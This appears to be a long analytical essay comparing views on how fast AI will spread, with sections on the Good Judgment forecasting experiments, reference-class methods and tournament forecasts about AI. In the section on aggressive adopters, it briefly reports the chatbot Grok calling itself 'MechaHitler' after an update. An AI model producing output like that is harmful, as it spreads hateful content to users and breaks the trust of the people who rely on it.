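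Much of the delay came from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned an overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners put machines wherever the belts could reach, often on several floors. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on a single floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings and workers with different training, and an owner whose old plant still made money had good reason to wait. Manufacturing productivity finally accelerated in the 1920s, and David estimated that electrification accounted for about half of the acceleration.

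Computers followed a similar course. American productivity growth picked up only around 1995, about two decades after the first personal computers went on sale. Access to new technologies, however, has tended to spread faster over time, as these approximate American figures show:

| Technology | First on sale | Reached about half | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in factories | 1882 | Half of mechanical power by 1919 | 37 |
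| Electricity at home | 1882 | Half of homes by 1925 | 43 |
| Cars | 1890s | Half of households by the late 1920s | 30 |
| Personal computers | Mid-1970s | Half of households by 2000 | 25 |
| Internet | About 1990 | Half of adults by 2000 | 10 |

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, has spread even faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that it reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also finds that AI has spread faster than most technologies in history, and that technology adoption in general has been speeding up. A forecaster who averaged the past cases would have expected AI to reach people much later than it did.

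Narayanan and Kapoor object that counting users measures the wrong thing. They cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after its launch, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But a computer was expensive and a chatbot can be free, and most people used the chatbot rarely. AI use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and the study put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%. Those figures fit a simple formula:

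productivity gain = share of hours using AI × gain per hour of use

The gain per hour works out to 25% at both ends of the range. If that held, workers would have to use AI for a fifth of all working hours to raise productivity by 5%.

Electrification supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, since putting a motor in a factory did little until the owner rearranged the work, but it is weaker evidence about how long the delay will last. Much of the 40 years was spent replacing buildings and machinery, whereas most office uses of AI run on computers that firms already own. Firms still have to change routines, training and rules, but new firms have fewer old routines to change. During electrification, fast-growing industries, which were building new plants anyway, were among the first to adopt the new factory layout. The history gives good reason to expect a lag, but there are too few cases,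 and their delays vary too much, to predict whether it will last ten years or forty.

### Cautious and aggressive adopters

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and co-authors replied that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The same research group produced *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes better than people at virtually every task within about two years.

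A hospital needs meetings, a budget and training sessions before it can use a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a patient straight away. Alexander and co-authors cite surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They think AI spreads this way because it is general and somewhat like a person, so a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal, with or without their employer's permission. Companies are not always careful either. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and people kept using it to check facts.

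In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They also criticised a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Instagram or Facebook. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until people's friends join, and ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

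They also looked more closely at doctors. A majority told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% probably depends on whom each survey asked and what counted as a clinical decision. A doctor who asks for a second opinion also keeps responsibility for the patient, and even an unreliable assistant can help to catch mistakes. The evidence from 2024 on safety-critical uses therefore favours Narayanan and Kapoor, though we can learn little from it about uses that employers don't know about.

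The two sides also focus on different adopters. Alexander and co-authors care most about AI companies, the government and the military. They note that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, and that 51% of government employees in one survey used AI at least several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures. That limit is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but slow adoption by hospitals is weak evidence of how quickly the military will adopt AI, which is one of their critics' main worries.

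Alexander and co-authors also doubt that hours of use measure importance well. They suggest that an official might have worked out the April 2025 tariffs in a single chatbot session, because the rates matched a method that popular models recommended. The government denies this and nobody has proved it. Still, one short conversation could matter more than a million routine ones, and a survey of working hours would not show this.

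AI companies are a further problem for the comparison, because they could use AI to speed up AI research without waiting for regulators or slow customers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need to test a drug on people. They accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some such discontinuity occurs. The forecast therefore doesn't cover the case that the AI Futures Project thinks most likely.

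### Is AI the same kind of technology?

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of the evidence for slow adoption but denies that it makes AI normal. It argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions rather than the technology, and that a change can begin gradually and still end up larger than any before it. It even calls Narayanan and Kapoor "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

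The essay also disputes the reference class, arguing that search engines, smartphones and social media are closer to AI than personal computers are, and that they became widely used within years. More importantly, every earlier general-purpose technology gave people better tools to direct with their minds, whereas AI can do some of the thinking itself. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and offices. If AI and robots could do any job, displaced workers would have no similar work to move to. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability.

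We can't tell from past technologies how quickly AI will spread, because all of them left plenty of work that only people could do. Many earlier predictions of upheaval failed, but that doesn't mean upheaval will never come. Alexander and co-authors make a similar point with an article from early March 2020, in which the economist Tyler Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus, and "base-raters", who trusted that the world seldom changes quickly. The growthers were right that time. Alexander and co-authors concede that one could list scares that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. They argue for preparing under uncertainty, which is sensible, but their argument gives no reason to think that AI in particular will spread quickly.

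### Common ground with the *AI 2027* authors

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk and lists eleven points of agreement. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

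The two sides disagree about how soon "strong AGI" will arrive. By this they mean systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until then, with industries handing over tasks slowly as they become convinced that AI is reliable and build what they need to use it. Both also accept that AI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least 50 years.

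The group also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that governments should watch for companies accelerating AI research in secret. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but at least in mathematics, it has progressed faster than that. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

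If both camps expect gradual diffusion until strong AGI arrives, then gradual diffusion in 2025 and 2026 can't show which of them is right about 2035. Adoption data can still test the narrower claim that organisations change slowly even when a capable tool is cheap and easy to obtain.

### Adoption and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Software is the strongest example of rapid change. Alexander and co-authors cite Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's statement that AI already wrote 30% of the company's code in 2025. A year later, according to *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, AI had written about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. The essay adds that people at some companies now write very little code by hand. Factories took two decades to make a comparable switch to electric motors.

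But AI can write all of a programmer's code and still do only part of the programmer's work. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the week typing code and the rest deciding what to build, checking it and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the typing instant, the same work takes 70% of the time, so output rises by a factor of at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43. To gain more, the firm has to speed up the other 70%, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delays. AI will probably also spread more slowly in other fields than in software, since programmers like trying new tools and can quickly test whether code runs.

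Figures for the whole economy look more normal. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, points out that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. Official output figures miss some of AI's benefit because many people use it for free. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid, or roughly half a percent of GDP. That is a lot for such a new technology, but it doesn't depart from the pattern of economic history.

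Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not yet fully do any job that existed in 2022, not even translation or customer support. Employment in an occupation can fall well before AI can do the whole job. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that translators and copywriters had already suffered substantial job losses. They described these as exceptions, because studies in realistic conditions generally found that AI helped professionals modestly and seldom replaced them.

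Job losses in a few occupations hurt the people affected, but earlier technologies caused them too. Thompson gives the example of the internal combustion engine, which displaced farm workers. A sudden fall in employment across many office jobs at once would be much harder to reconcile with a slow spread. With unemployment below 5%, there is no sign of such a fall.

The ordinary pattern fits what researchers know about how people take up new tools. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) describes adoption as a social process in which people spread information and learn. Early adopters show what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to use. Vinsel, a scholar of technology, finds the adoption of generative AI so far "totally normal, and boring even", but accepts that historians now know the technology is useful for research. AI has broken the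 pattern mainly in its number of users.

### Why slow adoption can still be dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor said in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. Thompson, for example, agreed with them about jobs but not about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), acknowledging that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt AI.

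Some harms require wide adoption, such as mass unemployment or a fault in an AI agent that runs almost every household device. Slow diffusion gives people time to notice these and respond. Other harms need only a few users, and average adoption rates are a poor guide to them because an average weights every hour of use equally, however much damage it could do. Suppose accountants use AI for 100 million hours a year and its mistakes cost $1 an hour, or $100 million in all. A criminal group uses it for 1,000 hours and has a 10% chance of causing a power failure that costs $10 billion. The group's expected damage is $1 billion, ten times the accountants' total, from about 0.001% of the hours. These numbers are invented, but a survey of working hours could not rule out a similar case.

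Narayanan and Kapoor therefore rest their case about misuse on a separate claim, that defenders can keep up with attackers. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no person could match. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Someone planning a biological attack would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not AI is involved. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer such measures, which they call resilience, to restrictions on AI models. They argue that restrictions would delay attackers by only a few months, because freely downloadable models are not far behind the best ones.

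The history of software flaws is encouraging, but this plan conflicts with the paper's own account of how technology spreads. The paper names schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and describes governments' record on resilience as underwhelming. It also expects organisations like these to adopt new technology slowly. For this kind of harm, slow adoption gives attackers an advantage, because an attacker can try a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money, train its staff and test the software before it can use the same model to repair its systems.

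## Do reference classes make forecasts more accurate, and which ones work best?

Narayanan and Kapoor looked at different past cases than their critics did, and the two groups made different forecasts. Researchers have tested whether looking at past cases makes forecasts more accurate, and a few have also tested how to choose the cases.

### The Good Judgment experiments

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, held yearly forecasting tournaments on questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, which beat four other university teams, recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them as they forecast. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes one of these experiments, which lasted all four years. The researchers randomly assigned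 volunteers to either a training course of less than an hour or no training. The course taught people to start from "comparison classes", its name for reference classes, and also to average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases.

Trained forecasters had better Brier scores in every year:

| Year | Average score without training | Average score with training | Improvement |
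|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The scores are on Brier's original scale, where someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The gains are modest, but they came from less than an hour of teaching and lasted through a season of about nine months. Because participants were randomly assigned to the course, it is the most likely cause of the gains.

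It is harder to say which part of the course helped. In the first year, a third group of volunteers learned to think in scenarios instead, which is closer to the inside view. They practised imagining best and worst cases, questioning their assumptions and looking for the main causes at work. Their scores were 11% better than those of untrained forecasters, compared with 10% for the group whose probability course covered comparison classes. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) analysed a larger sample from the same year, which included people working in teams, and found that the probability course beat the scenario course by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.026). The two analyses suggest that learning about probability has some advantage, but that people also gain from almost any lesson that makes them think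 more carefully.

In the third year, trained forecasters also made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question, counting revisions, while untrained forecasters made 1.9. Revising often improves a score by itself, because later forecasts can use later news. Chang and colleagues estimate that in the first and third years, part of the benefit of training came from this extra effort. The extra effort can't explain the whole benefit, because Mellers and colleagues found that training still helped after they accounted for when people forecast and how often they revised.

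In the fourth year, the researchers tried to separate the effects of the course's different parts. When trained forecasters explained a forecast, they could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Forecasts with "comparison classes" ticked in their explanations (580 explanations) scored 0.17 on average, compared with 0.49 for forecasts explained by the untrained group. This is the paper's most striking result, but also one of its least reliable.

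Trained forecasters who ticked no box averaged 0.37, so the gap between people who had taken the same course is 0.20 rather than 0.32. The boxes also depend on forecasters reporting their own reasoning correctly, and a tick may reflect the question rather than the method. Explanations marked "post-mortem" had the worst average, 1.04, presumably because people hold post-mortems after they have been wrong. Similarly, people may tick "comparison classes" mostly when a good class is easy to find and the answer is fairly clear. If the question is whether a president who has held power for 20 years will lose it within three months, the base rate is easy to look up and usually right. The paper describes the scores as standardised within each question, which should remove much of this effect, but some forecasters could still have ticked the box after the answer had become obvious.

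The ticked explanations are also too few to account for most of the benefit of training. They made up 580 of the trained group's 6,714, and leaving them out would raise that group's average from about 0.40 to about 0.43, still well below 0.49. Either the rest of the course produced most of the benefit, or many forecasters used base rates without ticking the box.

### Searching forecasters' explanations for base rates

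Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, examined what forecasters wrote instead of relying on self-reports. They collected 200 explanations, half of which used a comparison class, and trained a program to tell the two kinds apart by their vocabulary. Words such as "year", "average", "past" and "highest" were good signs of a comparison class. When asked whether North Korea would test a medium-range missile that summer, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, which is an inside view. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017, which is the beginning of a base rate. The program is imprecise, and its ratings correlated at only 0.52 with those of human readers, but it still identified accurate forecasters better than the tick-box self-reports did.

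In a 2019 tournament, the correlation between a person's use of reference classes and their accuracy was 0.18 across 485 paid online workers. In the Good Judgment data, it was 0.32 across 1,948 forecaster-years, where one forecaster-year is one person's record for one season. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with using reference classes, about 3% in the first group and 10% in the second. A measure of how far people weighed opposing points of view correlated with accuracy about as strongly, at 0.20 and 0.28.

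This correlation is good evidence for favouring forecasters who mention past cases when choosing among them from samples of their writing. It doesn't show that a given forecaster would improve by mentioning past cases, because people who look up base rates may also be more intelligent or more diligent. Diligent people tend to write more, and in the 2019 data long explanations scored much higher for comparison classes. Karvetski and colleagues found that comparison classes predicted accuracy significantly better than length did, but length is only one sign of effort, so diligence may still explain some of the correlation.

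The higher figure, 0.32, may also partly reflect the difference between elite teams and everyone else. The Good Judgment data include superforecasters, whom the project selected for their accuracy and grouped into elite teams. They account for 254 of the 1,948 forecaster-years, had able teammates to learn from, and wrote the longest explanations. The online workers had no teams, so their figure of 0.18 is the cleaner estimate.

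Randomly assigned training made people use more comparison classes and also made them more accurate, which is slight evidence that using comparison classes improves accuracy. But the training also changed other habits, which could explain the improvement. Researchers could settle this by teaching base rates alone to one random group and the rest of the course to another. Chang and colleagues suggest testing each principle separately in future tournaments.

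### Which past cases?

Sometimes using a reference class matters more than which one is chosen. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction, but it had none. Chang and colleagues calculate the base rates that a forecaster who knew nothing about Iraq might have used. About 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons (8 of 194), about 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological ones (26 of 194), and in the Middle East the figure was about 17% (3 of 18). The highest rate is four times the lowest, but all are far from certainty, and any of them should have made the analysts recheck their evidence.

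The example was chosen with hindsight, and its reference class doesn't account for Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s. A class of countries that had used such weapons would be much closer to the case and would probably have a higher base rate, but it would have very few members.

Forecasters can also narrow a class by using what has already happened. According to *Revenge of the experts building better conflict predictions*, an article from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies international conflict, 17% of international crises since 1945 reached full-scale war. The share would be far lower if the class included every hostile speech and border incident. Once two countries are in a crisis, past crises are the better guide, because most of the harmless incidents never became crises.

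### Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer's two tests

People in business often pick past cases from memory. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* quotes the head of a large film studio who normally forecast a film's revenue from one earlier film and had never used more than two. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tested whether a wider set of cases produces better forecasts.

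Their first test, which Collins cites, was on private equity, where investors buy companies hoping to sell them at a profit. A reference class of past deals gave more accurate forecasts than a few familiar deals did. McKinsey Quarterly describes a similar experiment in more detail. A group at a private equity company forecast the return on a current investment by tracing the steps needed to reach its targets, and the median answer was about 50%. The group then filled in a table comparing the investment with others of similar kinds, and saw that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The gap strongly suggests optimism, but it can't prove that the forecast was wrong, because the investment was still under way.

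In the second test, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer compared two ways to forecast film revenue. One was regression, a common method that uses data on past films to estimate how much each feature, such as a larger budget or a famous actor, adds to revenue. It then applies the same estimates to every film. The other method, which they call similarity-based forecasting, starts from whole past films and gives more weight to those that are more like the new one. The similarity-based forecasts were more accurate.

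In its simplest form, a similarity-weighted forecast is an average:

forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here y₁ is the outcome of the first past case, s₁ is its similarity to the new case, and so on for all n cases. Suppose a studio is planning a comedy set in space and finds three earlier films. The numbers are invented:

| Past film | Revenue | Similarity (0 to 1) | Revenue × similarity |
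|---|---|---|---|
| A comedy set on a space station | $150 million | 0.8 | $120 million |
| A serious space drama | $60 million | 0.6 | $36 million |
| A comedy set on a submarine | $20 million | 0.6 | $12 million |
| **Total** | | **2.0** | **$168 million** |

The forecast is $168 million divided by 2.0, or $84 million. A plain average of the three films would give about $77 million, and an executive who relied on the closest film alone would forecast $150 million.

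With this method, the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether a film belongs in the class, but still has to judge how similar it is to the planned one. If the studio rated the space-station comedy at 1.0 and the other two at 0.1, the forecast would jump to about $132 million. With weights that uneven, the forecast is close to a single analogy. An executive who wants the film made could also easily choose weights that produce the number they need. It is safer if someone with no stake in the project rates the films, and if the ratings are final before anyone looks at the revenues.

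### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a structured way to use analogies when data are scarce. They asked experts to predict the decisions that people would make in eight real conflicts. Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. In the structured method, each expert listed as many similar past conflicts as they could, rated how similar each one was, and noted which possible outcome of the new conflict it suggested. An administrator, rather than the expert, then turned these notes into a forecast. The structured method raised accuracy to 46%. Working with other people did not improve accuracy.

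The gain is large for such a simple procedure. Part of it may come from having someone other than the expert take the last step, since an expert who has already made up their mind can't then explain away an awkward precedent. The method did best, at 60%, among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Experts weren't randomly assigned to that group, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways, or analogies may have been easier to find for the more predictable conflicts. Experience alone is unlikely to explain the result, because *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) found that more experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones when they relied on unaided judgement.

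Past cases are also not always the best guide available. In related experiments, forecasts from role-play, in which people acted out the conflict, were right 62% of the time, compared with 45% for structured analogies. Role-play works from the details of the case, so here a kind of inside view was more accurate than the outside view. It succeeded because people had to respond to each other's moves, which are hard for a forecaster to imagine alone.

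In these experiments and those of Lovallo and colleagues, people chose the similar cases subjectively, and so were liable to choose whatever came to mind most easily. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021) raise this objection in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*. They wanted a method that would pick the cases by rule.

### Similar cases or many cases?

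Any such rule involves a trade-off between similarity and sample size. A narrow class contains cases more like the new one, but fewer of them, so chance has more influence on the base rate. A broad class gives a more stable base rate, but its cases may differ too much from the new one for that rate to apply.

Statistics can show when each is better. If a fraction p of cases in a class have some outcome, the typical error in estimating p from n cases is:

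√(p(1 − p)/n)

A broad reference class can give a more accurate forecast than a narrow one that contains few cases. Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely a new software project is to fail, and the true failure rates, which it doesn't know, are 20% for hospital software and 25% for software in general. If it estimates the rate from 20 past hospital projects, the typical error is √(0.2 × 0.8/20), or about 9 percentage points. If it uses 2,000 software projects of all kinds, chance alone causes an error of only about 1 point, but the 5-point difference between the true rates brings the total to about 5. The narrow class would become more accurate at around 62 hospital projects.

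In practice nobody knows in advance how far off the broad class is, but the calculation still shows why Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, rather than simply the narrowest class. It also suggests starting from the broad rate and moving towards the narrow one as cases accumulate. Kahneman and Tversky's correction for intuitive estimates works in a similar way.

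Flyvbjerg's method leaves this choice to the project planner. Theising and colleagues ran a large direct test on company sales, where there are far more past cases than in construction. They used records of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm in each year, they built a reference class of earlier firms that were similar on one characteristic, such as size or profit margin, and looked at how fast those firms' sales then grew. They tried 27 characteristics, three class sizes and four lengths of history.

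They judged a class by how well its spread of outcomes matched firms' actual growth. In a well-matched class, actual growth would fall in the lowest tenth of the class's outcomes about a tenth of the time, in the next tenth equally often, and so on. For forecasts one year ahead, the best classes came very close to this. They grouped firms whose profit margins had recently changed by a similar amount. Classes of firms in the same industry, the comparison analysts usually choose, did worst at one, three and five years but better at ten. The obvious class was also not the most useful in Lovallo and Kahneman's example of the chemical plant.

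Theising and colleagues also found that the size of the class made little difference. This is only weak evidence that the trade-off hardly matters, because their test could not have shown much of the benefit of a narrow class. Forecasts can have the right spread on average without distinguishing one case from another. Brier's imaginary forecaster, who gave rain a 30% chance every day, was right on average but could not tell wet days from dry ones. Likewise, a class of all American firms could do quite well on the test while giving the same forecast for a start-up and a railway.

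A later paper, *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024), matched firms on several characteristics at once. The simplest way to do this is to keep only the firms that are close on every characteristic, but the class then shrinks quickly. Suppose there are 10,000 past firms, and a tenth are close to the new firm on each of four unrelated characteristics. About 1,000 are close on the first, 100 on the first two, 10 on the first three, and only one on all four. Theising required at least 20 firms in a class, so the class in this example would be too small with three characteristics.

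One solution is to rank all firms on each characteristic, add up how far each past firm's ranks are from the new firm's, and keep the firms with the smallest totals. Very close matches on some characteristics can then offset a difference on another. Theising first combined overlapping characteristics into a few summary measures, which made it practical to use many characteristics. This improved the fit by between 38% and 71%, depending on the forecast horizon. The gain came from better matching, without shrinking the class to a handful of near-identical firms.

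With enough data, a forecaster can use past errors to choose how many cases to include. *Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors* predicts a company's earnings by finding firms with similar earnings histories and taking the median of what they earned next. The researchers chose the number of matching firms that gave the smallest errors between 1979 and 1995, and reserved later years for testing.

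A well-chosen class can still mislead about an unusual case. Theising and colleagues compared their classes with professional analysts' forecasts for two companies. The 15 forecasts for 3M, a manufacturer, were close to the middle of its class. The 43 forecasts for Amazon ranged from about 14% to 23% growth in the coming year, rates that only between a quarter and an eighth of the firms in its class had achieved. Theising and colleagues advised the analysts to check that they had good reasons for such optimism. The analysts seem to have had them, because Amazon's sales grew by about 20% in 2019. One success is weak evidence against a general tendency to optimism, but it illustrates that a forecast far from the base rate needs strong evidence and isn't necessarily a mistake.

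### How far the evidence reaches

Nearly all of this research concerns events that happen often and soon. Tournament questions stayed open for an average of 97 days in the 2019 data and 102 days in the first two Good Judgment years, when the longest lasted 418 days. Forecasters could see their scores and learn from them. Many arguments about AI concern harms that have never happened and may be decades away, so nobody can practise forecasting them in this way.

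Forecasts are less accurate further from the outcome, even within a few months. In the second Good Judgment year, untrained forecasters working alone scored 0.46 in the first week of a question, hardly better than the 0.5 for answering 50% every time, and 0.26 in its last week. Superforecasters went from 0.25 to 0.07. The company sales forecasts also generally fitted less well over longer periods. Reference classes may still be useful over decades. They might lose accuracy more slowly than intuition does, since they depend less on the latest news, but these experiments were too short to test that.

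The research also provides little evidence about very small probabilities. Karvetski and colleagues left out forecasts made when the crowd was already at least about 95% sure of the right answer. This was a sensible way to exclude questions whose outcome was no longer in doubt, but it removed some 40% of the forecasts, so the correlation of 0.18 comes from questions where the outcome was fairly open. Someone who is good at telling a 30% chance from a 60% chance may not be good at telling one in 100 from one in 10,000.

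Scoring is nearly useless for comparing forecasts of very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. A government might respond very differently to the two forecasts. If nothing happens, their Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale are 0.0001 and 0.000001. If the catastrophe happens, they are 0.980 and 0.998. The difference is tiny in both cases, and it would take a very large number of similar forecasts to show which forecaster was better.

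All of these methods also rest on an assumption that matters more for AI than the length of the forecast. Theising and colleagues explicitly assume that the relationship between a firm's characteristics and its later growth stays much the same over time. They could check this against 70 years of records, and it held well enough for their purposes. According to the novelty argument, the same kind of assumption fails for AI. A tournament about elections and missile tests can't settle that dispute, however well its winners used base rates, because elections and missile tests work much the same way from one year to the next.

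The findings apply most directly to AI questions like those in the tournaments, such as whether a model will reach a certain score by the end of the year. Forecasters have now made predictions on many such questions, and the outcomes of some are known.

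## How well have skilled forecasters done on questions about AI?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts about AI and other threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

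Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the near future.

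### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had done so by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

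| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models produced all four results, so they are not four separate wins for the experts. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and one in 500 for the experts, which would favour the experts' picture of AI by about 65 to 1. If the results depended entirely on one shared cause, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the odds would be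 less than 4 to 1. The right figure is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. People who expect every technology to advance quickly would produce the same pattern, so the experts' better AI forecasts are only modest evidence of special insight into AI.

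Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence of how well someone forecasts quantities that change fast.

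### Forecasts made since 2025

Later forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most came through the newsletter and social media account of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and they tended to expect rapid change. Half thought that machines would do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

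| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 41% |
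| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks, overestimated public concern and badly underestimated revenue. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. That miss is harder to interpret, because the outcome depended on OpenAI's caution as well as what its models could do.

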